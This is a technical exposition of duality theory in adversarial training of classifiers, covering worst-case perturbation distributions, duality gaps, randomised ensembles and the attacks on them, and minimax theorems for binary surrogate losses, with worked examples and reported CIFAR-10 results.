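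Robey and colleagues observe that their space contains no point masses and conclude that the optimal distribution is "non-atomic". But when the worst perturbations have zero volume, no optimal density exists. The equality still holds if we read "max" as "supremum", the least upper bound. Robey keeps the maximum in his 2024 thesis, but two other papers that build on the result write a supremum. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) applies the equality to image transformations such as rotations. *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning* (Moro and Chamon, 2024) applies it to networks that solve differential equations, where the worst case is over points in space and time.

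Robey and colleagues also infer that finding worst-case perturbations is not essential for solving the adversarial training problem. The attacker doesn't need exact maximisers, but still needs near-maximisers. If the average loss under λ is within 0.01 of S, then by Markov's inequality at least 90% of λ's mass lies on perturbations whose loss is within 0.1 of S. An attacker who can sample from such a λ can therefore find perturbations that are almost as bad as the worst.

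Strictly, the value that densities approach is the essential supremum, the smallest ceiling that the loss exceeds only on a set of zero volume. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) relaxes the epigraph form by letting the loss exceed the ceiling with small probability over perturbations, and recovers the essential supremum when that probability is zero. The essential supremum equals the supremum for a continuous loss on a ball. The two can differ for a discontinuous loss, because a spike at a single point raises the supremum but doesn't change the average under any density.

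Densities also require Δ to have positive volume. If an attacker must submit ordinary image files, every colour value is a whole number. Changing each value by at most 8 then allows up to 17 choices per value, so Δ is a finite set with zero volume. The multipliers are then ordinary probabilities, one for each perturbation, and putting probability one on the worst perturbation attains the maximum.

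### The truncated-loss formula

Proposition 3.2 gives a formula for the attacker's distribution when p = q = 2. For each example there are constants μ and γ > 0 such that

$$\lambda^\star(\delta)=\left[\frac{g(\delta)-\mu}{\gamma}\right]_+,\qquad [z]_+=\max(0,z).$$

In words, discard every perturbation whose loss is below a threshold μ, and weight the others by how far their loss exceeds it.

To derive the formula, note first that the attacker can choose λ separately for each example, so it is enough to solve the problem for one. Then add a cap c on the squared $L^2$ norm of the density:

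$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \int_\Delta\lambda\,g\,d\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\int_\Delta\lambda\,d\delta=1,\quad\int_\Delta\lambda^2\,d\delta\le c.$$

The squared norm measures how concentrated a density is. It is smallest for the uniform density, where it equals one divided by the volume of Δ, and it grows without limit as a density concentrates around a single point. If c is larger than this minimum, the uniform density satisfies the cap strictly, so Slater's condition holds and this convex problem has no duality gap.

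Attach a price μ to the condition that λ integrates to one and a price γ/2 to the cap. Apart from constants, the Lagrangian is

$$\int_\Delta\Big[g(\delta)\lambda(\delta)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lambda(\delta)^2-\mu\lambda(\delta)\Big]d\delta ,$$

and we can maximise it one δ at a time. The integrand is a downward parabola in the number λ(δ), with its peak at (g(δ) − μ)/γ. If the peak is negative, the best non-negative choice is zero. This gives the formula. The requirement that λ integrates to one then fixes μ for each γ, and the cap fixes γ.

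Robey and colleagues justify the cap by arguing that an optimal λ in $L^2$ has a finite norm, so a large enough c changes nothing. This assumes that an optimal density exists. If none does, every finite cap lowers the value, and the formula solves the capped problem instead of the original one.

The formula with γ > 0 is never exactly optimal for the original problem when the loss is continuous and not constant on a ball. The threshold μ must lie below S, or the density would be zero everywhere. By continuity, a region of positive volume then has losses strictly between μ and S. The formula puts some mass on that region, so the average loss is below S.

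Moro and Chamon avoid the problem by restating the result. For any tolerance, some threshold μ below the supremum S gives a truncated density whose average loss is within that tolerance of S. This holds because all the mass lies where the loss exceeds μ, so the average also exceeds μ, and we can set μ as close to S as we like. Hounie and colleagues penalise the squared norm instead of capping it, which amounts to choosing γ in advance, and they note that the resulting average may fall short of the worst case.

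### An example with one peak

Let the loss be g(δ) = 1 − δ² on the interval [−1, 1]. The worst perturbation is δ = 0, where the loss is 1. The loss is lower at every other point, so no probability density over perturbations attains an expected loss of 1.

A threshold of μ = 1 − a² keeps the perturbations with |δ| ≤ a. Scaled to integrate to one, the truncated density is

$$\lambda_a(\delta)=\frac{3\,(a^2-\delta^2)}{4a^3}\quad\text{for }|\delta|\le a,$$

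which corresponds to γ = 4a³/3. The average of δ² under this density is a²/5, so the expected loss is 1 − a²/5. The squared norm is 3/(5a).

| Density | Threshold μ | Expected loss | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | none | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Truncated, a = 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Truncated, a = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Truncated, a = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 6 |

As a shrinks, the expected loss approaches 1 and the squared norm grows without limit. For any given cap on the squared norm, the truncated density has the highest expected loss. For example, with a cap of 1.2, the truncated density has an expected loss of 0.95, while a uniform density on an interval of length 1/1.2 around zero has the same squared norm but an expected loss of only 0.942.

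The row with a = 1 has a threshold of zero, so its density is proportional to the loss itself. Robey and colleagues call this choice "over-smoothed" because it spreads mass over every perturbation with a positive loss. At the other extreme, as γ goes to zero, the density concentrates on the worst perturbations. In this example, the density approaches a point mass at δ = 0, which is not in the space of densities.

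### Noise augmentation and PGD as choices of distribution

Data augmentation trains a network on randomly altered copies of its inputs. In the formula for R(θ), this means choosing λ in advance, without adjusting it to the network. Robey and colleagues list Gaussian noise, Cutout (which removes random patches from images), CutMix (which replaces patches), and perturbations drawn from a generative model. The average loss under a fixed λ is a lower bound on the robust loss if λ only produces perturbations in Δ. A Gaussian can produce perturbations outside any bounded Δ, so we would have to truncate it first.

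The linear classifier with inputs y·(1, 0.1) from the previous section shows how such a fixed λ can affect training. Suppose each feature receives independent uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3, the same range the attacker may use.

| Weights | Average hinge loss under noise | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.075 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 0.058 | 0.5 |

Training on the noisy inputs favors the second classifier. The weak feature helps on average because independent noise in the two features partly cancels, but an attacker can push both features against the label at once.

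PGD's λ depends on the network. With a fixed starting point, PGD returns one perturbation for each example, so λ is a point mass. If the starting point is random, λ is the distribution of the final perturbations. Robey and colleagues recover PGD by removing the random noise from each gradient step of their sampling algorithm. Their steps follow the sign of the gradient of the log loss, which equals the sign of the loss gradient because the logarithm is increasing. A single PGD step is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

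With θ = 0.1, the one-dimensional loss (θ − δ)² from the previous section has a peak of 1.21 at δ = −1 and a lower peak of 0.81 at δ = 1. PGD moves left from any start below 0.1 and right from any start above it. If the start is drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], PGD reaches the higher peak 55% of the time and the lower one 45% of the time, for an expected loss of 1.03. Drawing δ itself uniformly, without PGD, gives an expected loss of 0.34. Keeping the best of five random starts finds the higher peak about 98% of the time, because a large share of starting points lead there. Only a small share would lead to a narrow peak, so five starts would be less likely to find it.

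### Linear, but not easy

Optimizing over distributions instead of single perturbations removes the local maxima. PGD can get stuck on the lower of two peaks because every path to the higher one first leads downhill. We can shift a distribution's mass directly from the lower peak to the higher one, and the average loss rises steadily as we do. However, we first have to know where the higher peak is.

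In the finite version of the problem, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 choices, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ perturbations. The attacker's problem is then a linear program with one unknown for each perturbation. Its solution puts all the probability on the perturbation with the largest loss, so solving the program means finding that perturbation. The program's linearity doesn't make the search easier unless the network has some further structure.

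Proposition 3.2 also requires the search. Its formula contains μ and γ, which depend on an integral over all of Δ, and choosing a threshold that brings the average close to S requires a good estimate of S. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that γ is unknown in advance and may be arbitrarily close to zero, in which case almost all of Δ has zero density. They therefore approximate the density by setting the threshold to zero. The resulting density is proportional to the loss, and Monte Carlo methods can sample from it without knowing the constant of proportionality. Hounie and colleagues do the same, as do Moro and Chamon.

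The error of this approximation depends on the dimension. The example extends to the loss 1 − ‖δ‖² on the unit ball in d dimensions, where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ. The maximum is still 1. The expected loss is 4/(d + 4) under the density proportional to the loss and 2/(d + 2) under the uniform density.

| Dimension d | Uniform density | Density proportional to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
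| 3 | 0.4 | 0.571 |
| 3,072 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 |

Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, where this loss is nearly zero, and weighting by the loss at most doubles the average. Raising the threshold would increase the average further, but reaching an expected loss of 0.95 in 3,072 dimensions requires confining the density to less than one part in 10¹⁹⁹⁷ of the ball's volume. In one dimension, the corresponding density covers half of the interval.

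The approximation is therefore far more reasonable for sampling a position, a time and a speed, as Moro and Chamon do in one experiment, than for perturbing every pixel in an image. Hounie and colleagues point out that even with few dimensions, the worst rotation or translation is hard to find because the loss of a deep network is irregular.

Gradients make the search practical in high dimensions because they point towards higher losses, so the attacker does not have to sample the whole of Δ. They do not guarantee that the search finds the worst perturbations, and the average loss may be small only because the distribution misses them.

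## How a non-convex set of networks opens the gap

A gap between P* and D* can arise only from the order in which the defender and the attacker choose. In the dual, the attacker commits to a distribution λ first, so the defender needs a network that does well only against that λ. There is a gap if no single network keeps the loss at or below D* against every attack.

### Two predictors and two perturbations

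Suppose one example has two possible perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂, and the predictor class contains only f₁ and f₂. Each predictor assigns probability 0 to the true label under one perturbation and 1 under the other. The loss is one minus this probability.

| | Loss under δ₁ | Loss under δ₂ | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker who sees the predictor can always cause a loss of 1, so P* = 1. Suppose instead that the attacker commits to δ₁ with probability q and to δ₂ with probability 1 − q. The expected loss is q for f₁ and 1 − q for f₂, and the defender chooses the predictor with the smaller loss. The attacker's best choice is q = 1/2, so D* = 1/2 and the gap is 1/2.

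If each of k predictors fails under a different perturbation and is right under all the others, P* is still 1 but D* is 1/k. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1.

*Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) studies the attacker's problem for a finite set of classifiers and includes a two-perturbation case much like this one. It proves that an optimal randomised attack needs only a bounded number of deterministic attacks, but that the problem is NP-hard.

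### A continuum of networks and perturbations

The second example is truly semi-infinite. It reverses the sign of the earlier one-dimensional loss, which becomes 1 − (θ − δ)², with θ and δ both in [−1, 1]. Whatever θ the defender chooses, the attacker can set δ = θ and cause a loss of 1, so P* = 1.

If the attacker commits to a distribution λ with mean m, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda}\big[1-(\theta-\delta)^2\big]=1-(\theta-m)^2-\operatorname{Var}(\delta).$$

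The defender puts θ as far from m as possible, at the opposite end of the interval, which leaves 1 − (1 + |m|)² − Var(δ). The attacker maximises this by always playing δ = 0, which makes both m and the variance zero. The dual value is therefore 0, and the gap is 1.

A defender who trains against δ = 0 ends up with θ = 1 or θ = −1 and measures a loss of 0. An attacker who sees θ then sets δ = θ, and the loss rises to 1.

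Of the hypotheses of the convex theorem, only convexity in θ fails here.

### The convex hull of the loss profiles

A network's loss profile is the list of its losses under every perturbation. In the first example, the profiles are (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a fixed λ, the expected loss is a weighted sum of the profile's entries, so it is linear in the profile. The minimum of a linear function over a set of points does not change if we replace the set with its convex hull, which contains all weighted averages of those points. D* is therefore the same for the hull as for the original set.

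P* depends on the largest entry of a profile, which is not linear, and an average of two profiles can have a smaller largest entry than either. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (1/2, 1/2), whose largest entry is 1/2, exactly D*. In the second example, each profile is a function of δ:

| | δ = −1 | δ = −½ | δ = 0 | δ = ½ | δ = 1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = −1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.25 | −3 | 1 |
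| θ = 1 | −3 | −1.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of these two profiles | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | 0 |
| θ = 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

The averaged profile is −δ², whose largest value is 0, and no single θ has a profile that low at every δ. With several examples, the profile has an entry for every perturbation of every example, and P* uses the average of each example's largest entry.

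A loss can be non-convex in the weights without producing a gap. For example, the squared error of the network θ₁θ₂x, from the end of the discussion of convex programs, is not convex in (θ₁, θ₂). But the error depends only on the product c = θ₁θ₂, which can be any real number, and it is convex in c. There is no gap because, for any average of profiles, the class contains a network whose loss under each perturbation is no higher than the average. A gap can open only if the class has no such network for some average.

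### Two repairs: randomising and averaging

Randomising the classifier closes the gap in both examples. A randomised classifier draws one network from a fixed distribution for each prediction. The attacker knows the distribution but must choose δ before the draw. In the first example, a fair coin flip between f₁ and f₂ has an expected loss of 1/2 under either perturbation. In the second, drawing θ = 1 or θ = −1 with equal probability gives the averaged profile in the table, so the worst expected loss is 0.

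If the attacker sees the draw before choosing a perturbation, the loss is 1 again in both examples. Repeated attempts also weaken the defence. An attacker who can submit the same perturbed input ten times, with a fresh coin flip each time, fools the first classifier at least once with probability above 99.9%.

Averaging the predictors' outputs is a deterministic alternative to randomising between them. In the first example, the average of f₁ and f₂ gives the true label probability 1/2 under both perturbations, so its loss is 1/2 and the gap closes. In the second, if we regard θ as the network's output, averaging 1 and −1 gives θ = 0, whose worst loss is still 1. Averaging never does worse than randomising when the loss is convex in the output, but the loss in the second example is concave.

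With a strictly convex loss, averaging can achieve a lower loss than randomising. Suppose the two predictors give the true label probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. Then P* = 2.30, and the coin flip achieves D* = 1.20, while the averaged predictor has a loss of 0.69. This loss can be below D* without contradicting weak duality because D* is a lower bound only for networks in the class, and the averaged predictor is outside it.

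The average of two networks' outputs is usually not a function in the class H, because computing it requires running both networks. Averaging their weights keeps the architecture but generally produces a different function.

### Games without a pure equilibrium

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues studied a two-class game between a classifier and an attacker. The classifier may be the sign of any continuous function, and the attacker is penalized slightly, either for each point moved or for the distance moved. They proved that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

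When the attacker incurs a penalty for each point it moves, it moves only the points that it can push across the decision boundary. This removes the positive examples from a strip on the positive side of the boundary. The negative examples in the strip stay there because the classifier already gets them wrong. The defender's best response is to predict "negative" throughout the strip, and the old attack is then no longer the best one. Without the penalty, an equilibrium can exist. In the example of two bell curves on a line, the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary, and the boundary remains optimal.

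Pinot and colleagues infer that the dual value of the penalised game lies strictly below the primal value. The absence of an equilibrium does not prove this, because a game with equal values still has no equilibrium if no strategy attains one of them. Their attacker is also deterministic, while the one in D* can randomise. This difference can matter. For example, the game with convex loss (θ − δ)² has no equilibrium if the attacker must pick a single δ, but it has no duality gap if the attacker can randomise.

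They also proved that a mixture can beat any single classifier in the penalised game. If h₂ is the best reply to the best attack on a classifier h₁, then using h₁ most of the time and h₂ occasionally gives a lower penalised risk than using h₁ alone. In a small illustrated example, the attacker succeeds on 8 points against the ordinary classifier, on 7 after adversarial training, and on 6.5 on average against a half-and-half mixture. Compared with the ordinary classifier, the mixture halves the success rate of six attacks but allows three new ones that work half the time.

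Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT) trains one network adversarially and a second on adversarial examples made against the first. On CIFAR-10, BAT's reported accuracy under an adapted PGD attack was 55%, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone.

### No gap when both players randomise

Meunier and colleagues settled the question for the game without a cost. Let μ be a distribution over weights. The value of the primal problem for randomised classifiers is

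$$P^\star_{\text{rand}}=\min_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big].$$

Their theorem is that this equals the dual value, provided that

- the loss is non-negative and bounded,
- the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input, so that wherever it jumps, it takes the higher value at the jump itself, and
- closed balls in the input space are compact, as they are in ordinary finite-dimensional space.

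The architecture is unrestricted. The error count qualifies if the network's output is continuous in the input and an output exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error. The second example's loss can be as low as −3, but adding 3 makes it non-negative and raises P* and D* by the same amount.

The proof describes the attacker's options as the set of all data distributions that result from moving each example by at most ε, possibly at random. This set is convex and, in a suitable sense, compact. The set of distributions over weights is convex for any architecture, since a mixture of two distributions is also a distribution. The expected loss is linear in each player's choice. A minimax theorem by Ky Fan, which requires only the attacker's set to be compact, then allows the order of minimization and maximization to be swapped.

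The attacker always has an optimal strategy, and the defender has one if the set of weights is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights. The two strategies then form a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own distribution. In the second example, the attacker plays δ = 0 and the defender draws θ = ±1. If the defender has no optimal strategy, it can still get arbitrarily close to D* with a mixture.

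Allowing the defender to randomise does not change the dual value. Once λ is fixed, an average over networks cannot be lower than the loss of the best network in it. Meunier and colleagues note this equality, and together with their theorem it gives the gap a concrete meaning:

$$P^\star-D^\star=P^\star-P^\star_{\text{rand}}.$$

The duality gap is the amount by which randomisation could lower the worst-case loss. In the earlier example on the real line, a coin flip between the two classifiers lowers the error from 1 to 3/4, which closes the whole gap of 1/4.

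The same argument covers deterministic classifiers if the loss is convex in the weights and the set of weights is convex. Unlike the semi-infinite theorem, this version applies to a full data distribution, not just a finite training set.

### Finding a good mixture

For a fixed list of L networks, finding the best mixing probabilities is a convex problem, and Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm for it. Each step attacks the current mixture, measures every network's loss on the attacked data, shifts probability away from the networks with higher losses, and projects the result back onto the set of valid probabilities. After T steps, the loss of the best mixture so far exceeds the optimum by at most 2M√L/√T plus a term for the attack's error, where M here is the upper bound on the loss. The guarantee assumes a nearly optimal attack at every step, and finding one is generally NP-hard.

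For deep networks, a heuristic alternates between training the networks on attacks against the mixture and updating its probabilities. With two to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was just over one percentage point higher than with standard adversarial training. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* proposes FRAT, which updates the networks' weights and mixing probabilities together. Its attacker samples perturbations by adding Gaussian noise to PGD steps. An idealised continuous-time version approaches a mixed equilibrium at a rate of about 1/T. However, this result assumes that the initial distribution covers the whole space of weights and that the weights move so slowly that they hardly change during the run. The mixture therefore improves almost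 entirely by shifting probability among the networks it started with. The image experiments use at most four networks, so the theorem gives little assurance that FRAT approaches a mixed equilibrium in them.

In those experiments, a single adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 47.6% on CIFAR-10 under two combined attacks. FRAT with four networks reached 49.4%, and the heuristic of Meunier and colleagues reached 47.3%. BAT had the highest accuracy under the first attack alone, 53.3%, but fell to 45.0% under both.

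### Stronger attacks on randomised classifiers

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) explains why the first reports were too optimistic. Adaptive PGD, the usual attack on a mixture, follows the gradient of the expected training loss. For linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking a combination of them that may not resemble any member of the mixture.

Two linear classifiers in the plane show the problem. Their outputs on a perturbed example are 0.9 + δ₁ and 0.9 + δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are now the coordinates of δ. A positive output is correct, and δ may have length at most 1. The perturbation (−1, 0) makes the first output −0.1, so a mixture that picks each classifier with probability 1/2 is wrong half of the time. But the perturbation with the highest expected logistic loss is (−0.71, −0.71), which leaves both outputs positive, at about 0.19. Adaptive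 PGD would therefore give an accuracy of 100%, when the true accuracy is 50%. More steps or restarts do not help, because the attack has already found the perturbation that maximizes the expected loss, and that perturbation does not maximize the error rate.

Their attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. It estimates the shortest step across each network's decision boundary and keeps the step only if it does not raise the mixture's expected accuracy. Against BAT mixtures of two ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 61.10% under adaptive PGD to 40.71% under ARC. The adversarially trained network alone had 45.66%. The mixture was worse than the single network for every architecture, dataset and norm they tested, and the best mixing probability was the one that always used the single network.

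The original accuracy figure is implausible even without a new attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that an attacker can fool BAT's second network on essentially every image, and that the mixture uses the first network about 90% of the time. On the 54.34% of images where the attacker can fool the first network, accuracy is therefore at most about 10%. On the rest, the attacker can still fool the second network, so accuracy is about 90%. Overall accuracy is then at most about 46.5%.

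The same two researchers then worked out when mixing does help. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023), they consider two classifiers with robust error rates η₁ and η₂. Let r be the share of examples on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. Mixing beats the better classifier exactly when r > |η₁ − η₂|. The best mixture is then always half and half, with an error of

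$$\tfrac12\,(\eta_1+\eta_2-r).$$

In the two-predictor example, η₁ = η₂ = r = 1, so the error is 1/2. In the real-line example, η₁ = η₂ = 1, but only the points at 0 count towards r, because moving a point at ±1 to 0 fools both classifiers. So r = 1/2 and the error is 3/4, as before.

The condition also explains BAT's failure, since its two networks have very different error rates. Making r large is difficult in practice because a perturbation that fools one network often fools another. If k networks all have the same error η, any mixture of them has an error of at least η/k.

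The improved method, BARRE, trains each new network on attacks against the whole current mixture, including the new network. With four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 48.72% to 52.13% under ARC. Adversarially training four networks from different random starting weights and mixing them gave 51.43%, so most of the gain did not depend on BARRE. A deterministic ensemble that averages the outputs of four networks reached 52.15%, but it has to run all four for every prediction.

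| Mixture on CIFAR-10 | Attack on the mixture | Single network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, 2 × ResNet-20 | Adaptive PGD | 45.66% | 61.10% |
| BAT, 2 × ResNet-20 | ARC | 45.66% | 40.71% |
| Heuristic of Meunier and colleagues, 4 networks | Two combined attacks | 47.6% | 47.3% |
| FRAT, 4 networks | Two combined attacks | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| BARRE, 4 × ResNet-18 | ARC | 48.72% | 52.13% |

These differences don't measure the duality gap, because neither the single networks nor the mixtures are known to be optimal, and the attacks may still be too weak. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023) defines two properties that a sound attack on a mixture should have, effectiveness and maximality, and shows that existing attacks lack at least one.

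### Replacing a mixture with one classifier

Random answers are unwelcome in some settings. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who alter their own data to get a better decision. It finds that randomising the classifier can help, but warns that existing regulations may restrict this.

With two classes, for any given mixture, some deterministic classifier does at least as well, though it may lie outside the original set of networks. Suppose the mixture predicts +1 at input x with probability p(x), and let a deterministic classifier predict +1 wherever p(x) exceeds a threshold τ. If the attacker can push p down to 0.7 on an example with label +1, it fools the mixture 30% of the time and fools the threshold classifier for the 30% of thresholds from 0.7 upwards. The same holds for label −1. The mixture's robust error is therefore the average of the threshold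 classifiers' robust errors over all τ between 0 and 1, so at least one of them does no worse than the mixture.

On the real line, thresholds below 1/2 give an error of 1. Higher thresholds give the classifier that always outputs −1, which has an error of 1/2. The average error over the thresholds is 3/4, the same as the coin flip's. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes which larger deterministic class contains such a replacement for several common kinds of randomised classifier.

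*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives another way to remove the randomness, which is to draw several predictors in advance and use their majority vote for every future prediction. This works well if, under every perturbation, most of the drawn predictors are right. With three predictors that each fail under a different perturbation, a vote among the three is always right, while a random choice has an error of 1/3. The vote fails in the two-predictor example because it always agrees with whichever predictor was drawn more often, and the attacker can fool that predictor every time.

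With three or more classes, even the best deterministic classifier of any kind may be worse than a mixture. Put three equally likely examples with different labels at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and let the attacker move each by up to 0.55. Any two examples can then reach a common point, but all three cannot. A deterministic classifier gives each common point a single label, so it can protect only one of the three examples, and P* = 2/3. A classifier that flips a fair coin between the two labels wherever two examples can meet has an error of 1/2. The attacker can guarantee 1/2 by moving each example to the midpoint of one of its two sides, chosen at random with equal probability, so D* = 1/2 and the gap is 1/6. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to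 analyse discrete data of this kind and identifies three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomisation to help.

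## What changes when the classifier may be any function

In the example on the real line, adding a third classifier that always outputs −1 closed the gap of 1/4. Theorists enlarge the class further and let the defender choose any measurable function, which excludes almost no function anyone could write down. P* and D* then depend only on the data, the loss and the perturbation set.

Ordinary classification becomes easy when the classifier may be any function, because the defender can choose the output at each input separately. The best output at x depends only on how likely each label is there, and the resulting average loss is a benchmark for every architecture. With an attacker, the defender can no longer choose outputs separately, because the output at x affects every example that the attacker can move to x, and the neighbourhoods of different examples overlap. Duality makes the separate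 choice possible again, because in the dual problem the attacker commits first and the defender then faces an ordinary classification problem.

A zero gap for all functions also limits the gap for networks. The minimum over a smaller class cannot be lower, so the dual value for a network class H is at least the dual value for all functions. If the latter equals $P^\star_{\text{all}}$, then

$$P^\star_H-D^\star_H\ \le\ P^\star_H-P^\star_{\text{all}}.$$

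The gap for networks is at most the amount by which the best network falls short of the best function.

If the loss is convex in the classifier's output, the gap is zero under some technical conditions, by the usual minimax argument. The average of two functions is a function, and a maximum of convex losses is convex, so the robust loss is convex in the function itself. This argument does not cover non-convex losses such as the error count, which can have a gap even when the defender may use any deterministic classifier. In the earlier example with three classes at the corners of a triangle, that gap is 1/6. The theorems below are for two classes.

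### A minimax theorem for two classes

Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, consider labels y = ±1 and losses of the form φ(y·f(x)), where the sign of f(x) is the prediction. They call such a loss a surrogate because it replaces the error count, which is hard to minimise directly. The function φ must be non-negative and non-increasing, must tend to zero as its argument grows, and must take the lower value wherever it jumps. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses meet these conditions, and so does the non-convex ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 1.

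Let P₊ and P₋ be the parts of the data distribution with labels +1 and −1. The attacker replaces them with P₊′ and P₋′, each within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original. Each plan for moving the mass of one distribution onto the other has a longest distance that any mass travels, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest of these over all plans. A ball of radius ε therefore contains everything the attacker can produce with a distribution λ when Δ is a norm ball of radius ε. There are two balls, one for each label, because the attacker cannot change labels.

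After the attack, let q′(z) be the share of the data at z that has label +1. The defender's best reply at z has the loss

$$C_\phi(q)=\inf_a\ \{\,q\,\phi(a)+(1-q)\,\phi(-a)\,\}\qquad\text{at } q=q'(z),$$

and the theorem states that

$$\inf_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(y f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]=\max_{P_+',\,P_-'}\ \int C_\phi\big(q'(z)\big)\,d(P_+'+P_-')(z).$$

Suppose 60% of the data is at 1 with label +1, 40% is at −1 with label −1, and ε = 1. The attacker can move all the data to 0, where q′ = 0.6.

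| Loss φ(a) | Defender's best constant output | Its robust loss | Value of the attack, C(0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e⁻ᵃ | 0.203 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − a) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ramp, min(1, max(0, 1 − a)) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An attacker cannot change a constant output, and the robust loss of that output equals the value of the attack. By weak duality, the constant output and the attack are both optimal, and the gap is zero.

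The same attack is optimal in all three rows. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that, in general, some attack is optimal for every admitted loss at once. The theorem holds for any finite measures P₊ and P₋, so it covers a finite training set as well as a full data distribution. The attacker's maximum is always attained, and the defender's minimum is attained if f may output ±∞, which the exponential loss requires at points where all the data has one label.

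If an attack and a function are both optimal, the attack is a worst case for the function, and the function is a best reply to the attack at almost every point of the attacked data. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If several networks come close to the optimal robust loss, an attack that depends only on the data should work against each of them. This explanation does not cover the networks in which Szegedy and colleagues first saw transfer, because ordinary training does not bring a network near the robust optimum. The paper also leaves open how to compute an optimal attack, although optimal transport methods can give numerical lower bounds on P*.

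### How the proof handles a non-convex loss

The proof first replaces the two losses φ(f) and φ(−f) with two separate functions, h₊ and h₋. The attacked cost

$$\Theta(h_+,h_-)=\int\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}h_+(x+\delta)\,dP_+(x)+\int\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}h_-(x+\delta)\,dP_-(x)$$

is convex in this pair, whatever the shape of φ. To keep the pair realistic, the proof requires

$$q\,h_+(x)+(1-q)\,h_-(x)\ \ge\ C_\phi(q)\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and all }q\in[0,1].$$

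These constraints are linear, so the allowed pairs form a convex set. It contains every pair that comes from a function f, and also others, such as averages of two such pairs. The relaxed problem could therefore have a lower minimum than the original.

The Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem, a duality theorem for convex functionals on infinite-dimensional spaces, shows that the relaxed problem has no duality gap. The theorem requires a point where both functionals are finite and one is continuous, a condition that serves the same purpose as Slater's. For data in a bounded region, the multipliers are measures. The objective Θ restricts them to the two Wasserstein balls, and the linear constraints produce the integral of C. For unbounded data, the proof truncates the distribution at a large radius and lets the radius grow.

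The relaxation does not lower the minimum. For the exponential loss, C(q) = 2√(q(1 − q)), which is smooth and strictly concave. For each q, only one pair (h₊, h₋) satisfies all the constraints and meets the constraint for that q with equality, and a single output produces that pair. The optimal pair therefore corresponds to a real function. The pair also yields a function q̂ that extends the label shares q′ under an optimal attack to every point within the attacker's reach. The optimal attack moves each example with label +1 to a point in its ball where q̂ is smallest, and each example with label −1 to a point where q̂ is largest.

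The same q̂ works for any other admitted loss. Let f(x) be the smallest output that is optimal when the share of label +1 is q̂(x). This output never falls as q̂ rises, so the attack still moves inputs to the worst points for f. By construction, f is also a best reply to the attack, so its robust loss equals the value of the attack and there is no gap. The argument relies on outputs ordered along a line from one label to the other, and three classes have no such order.

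### Counting errors

The error count does not quite fit this framework, because an output of exactly zero must count as one label or the other. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) credits Pydi and Jog with the first minimax theorem for the error count, which assumed that the data has a density. Frank and Niles-Weed remove this assumption and prove that both players have optimal choices. The dual objective uses C(q) = min(q, 1 − q), so D* is the largest error rate that an attacker can make unavoidable before seeing the classifier.

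The previous section suggests why the gap closes. The gap equals the benefit of randomising the classifier. With two labels, that benefit is zero if the allowed classifiers include the threshold classifiers, as they do here. This argument is not yet a proof, because the theorem of Meunier and colleagues requires a semicontinuity condition that an arbitrary measurable classifier may not satisfy.

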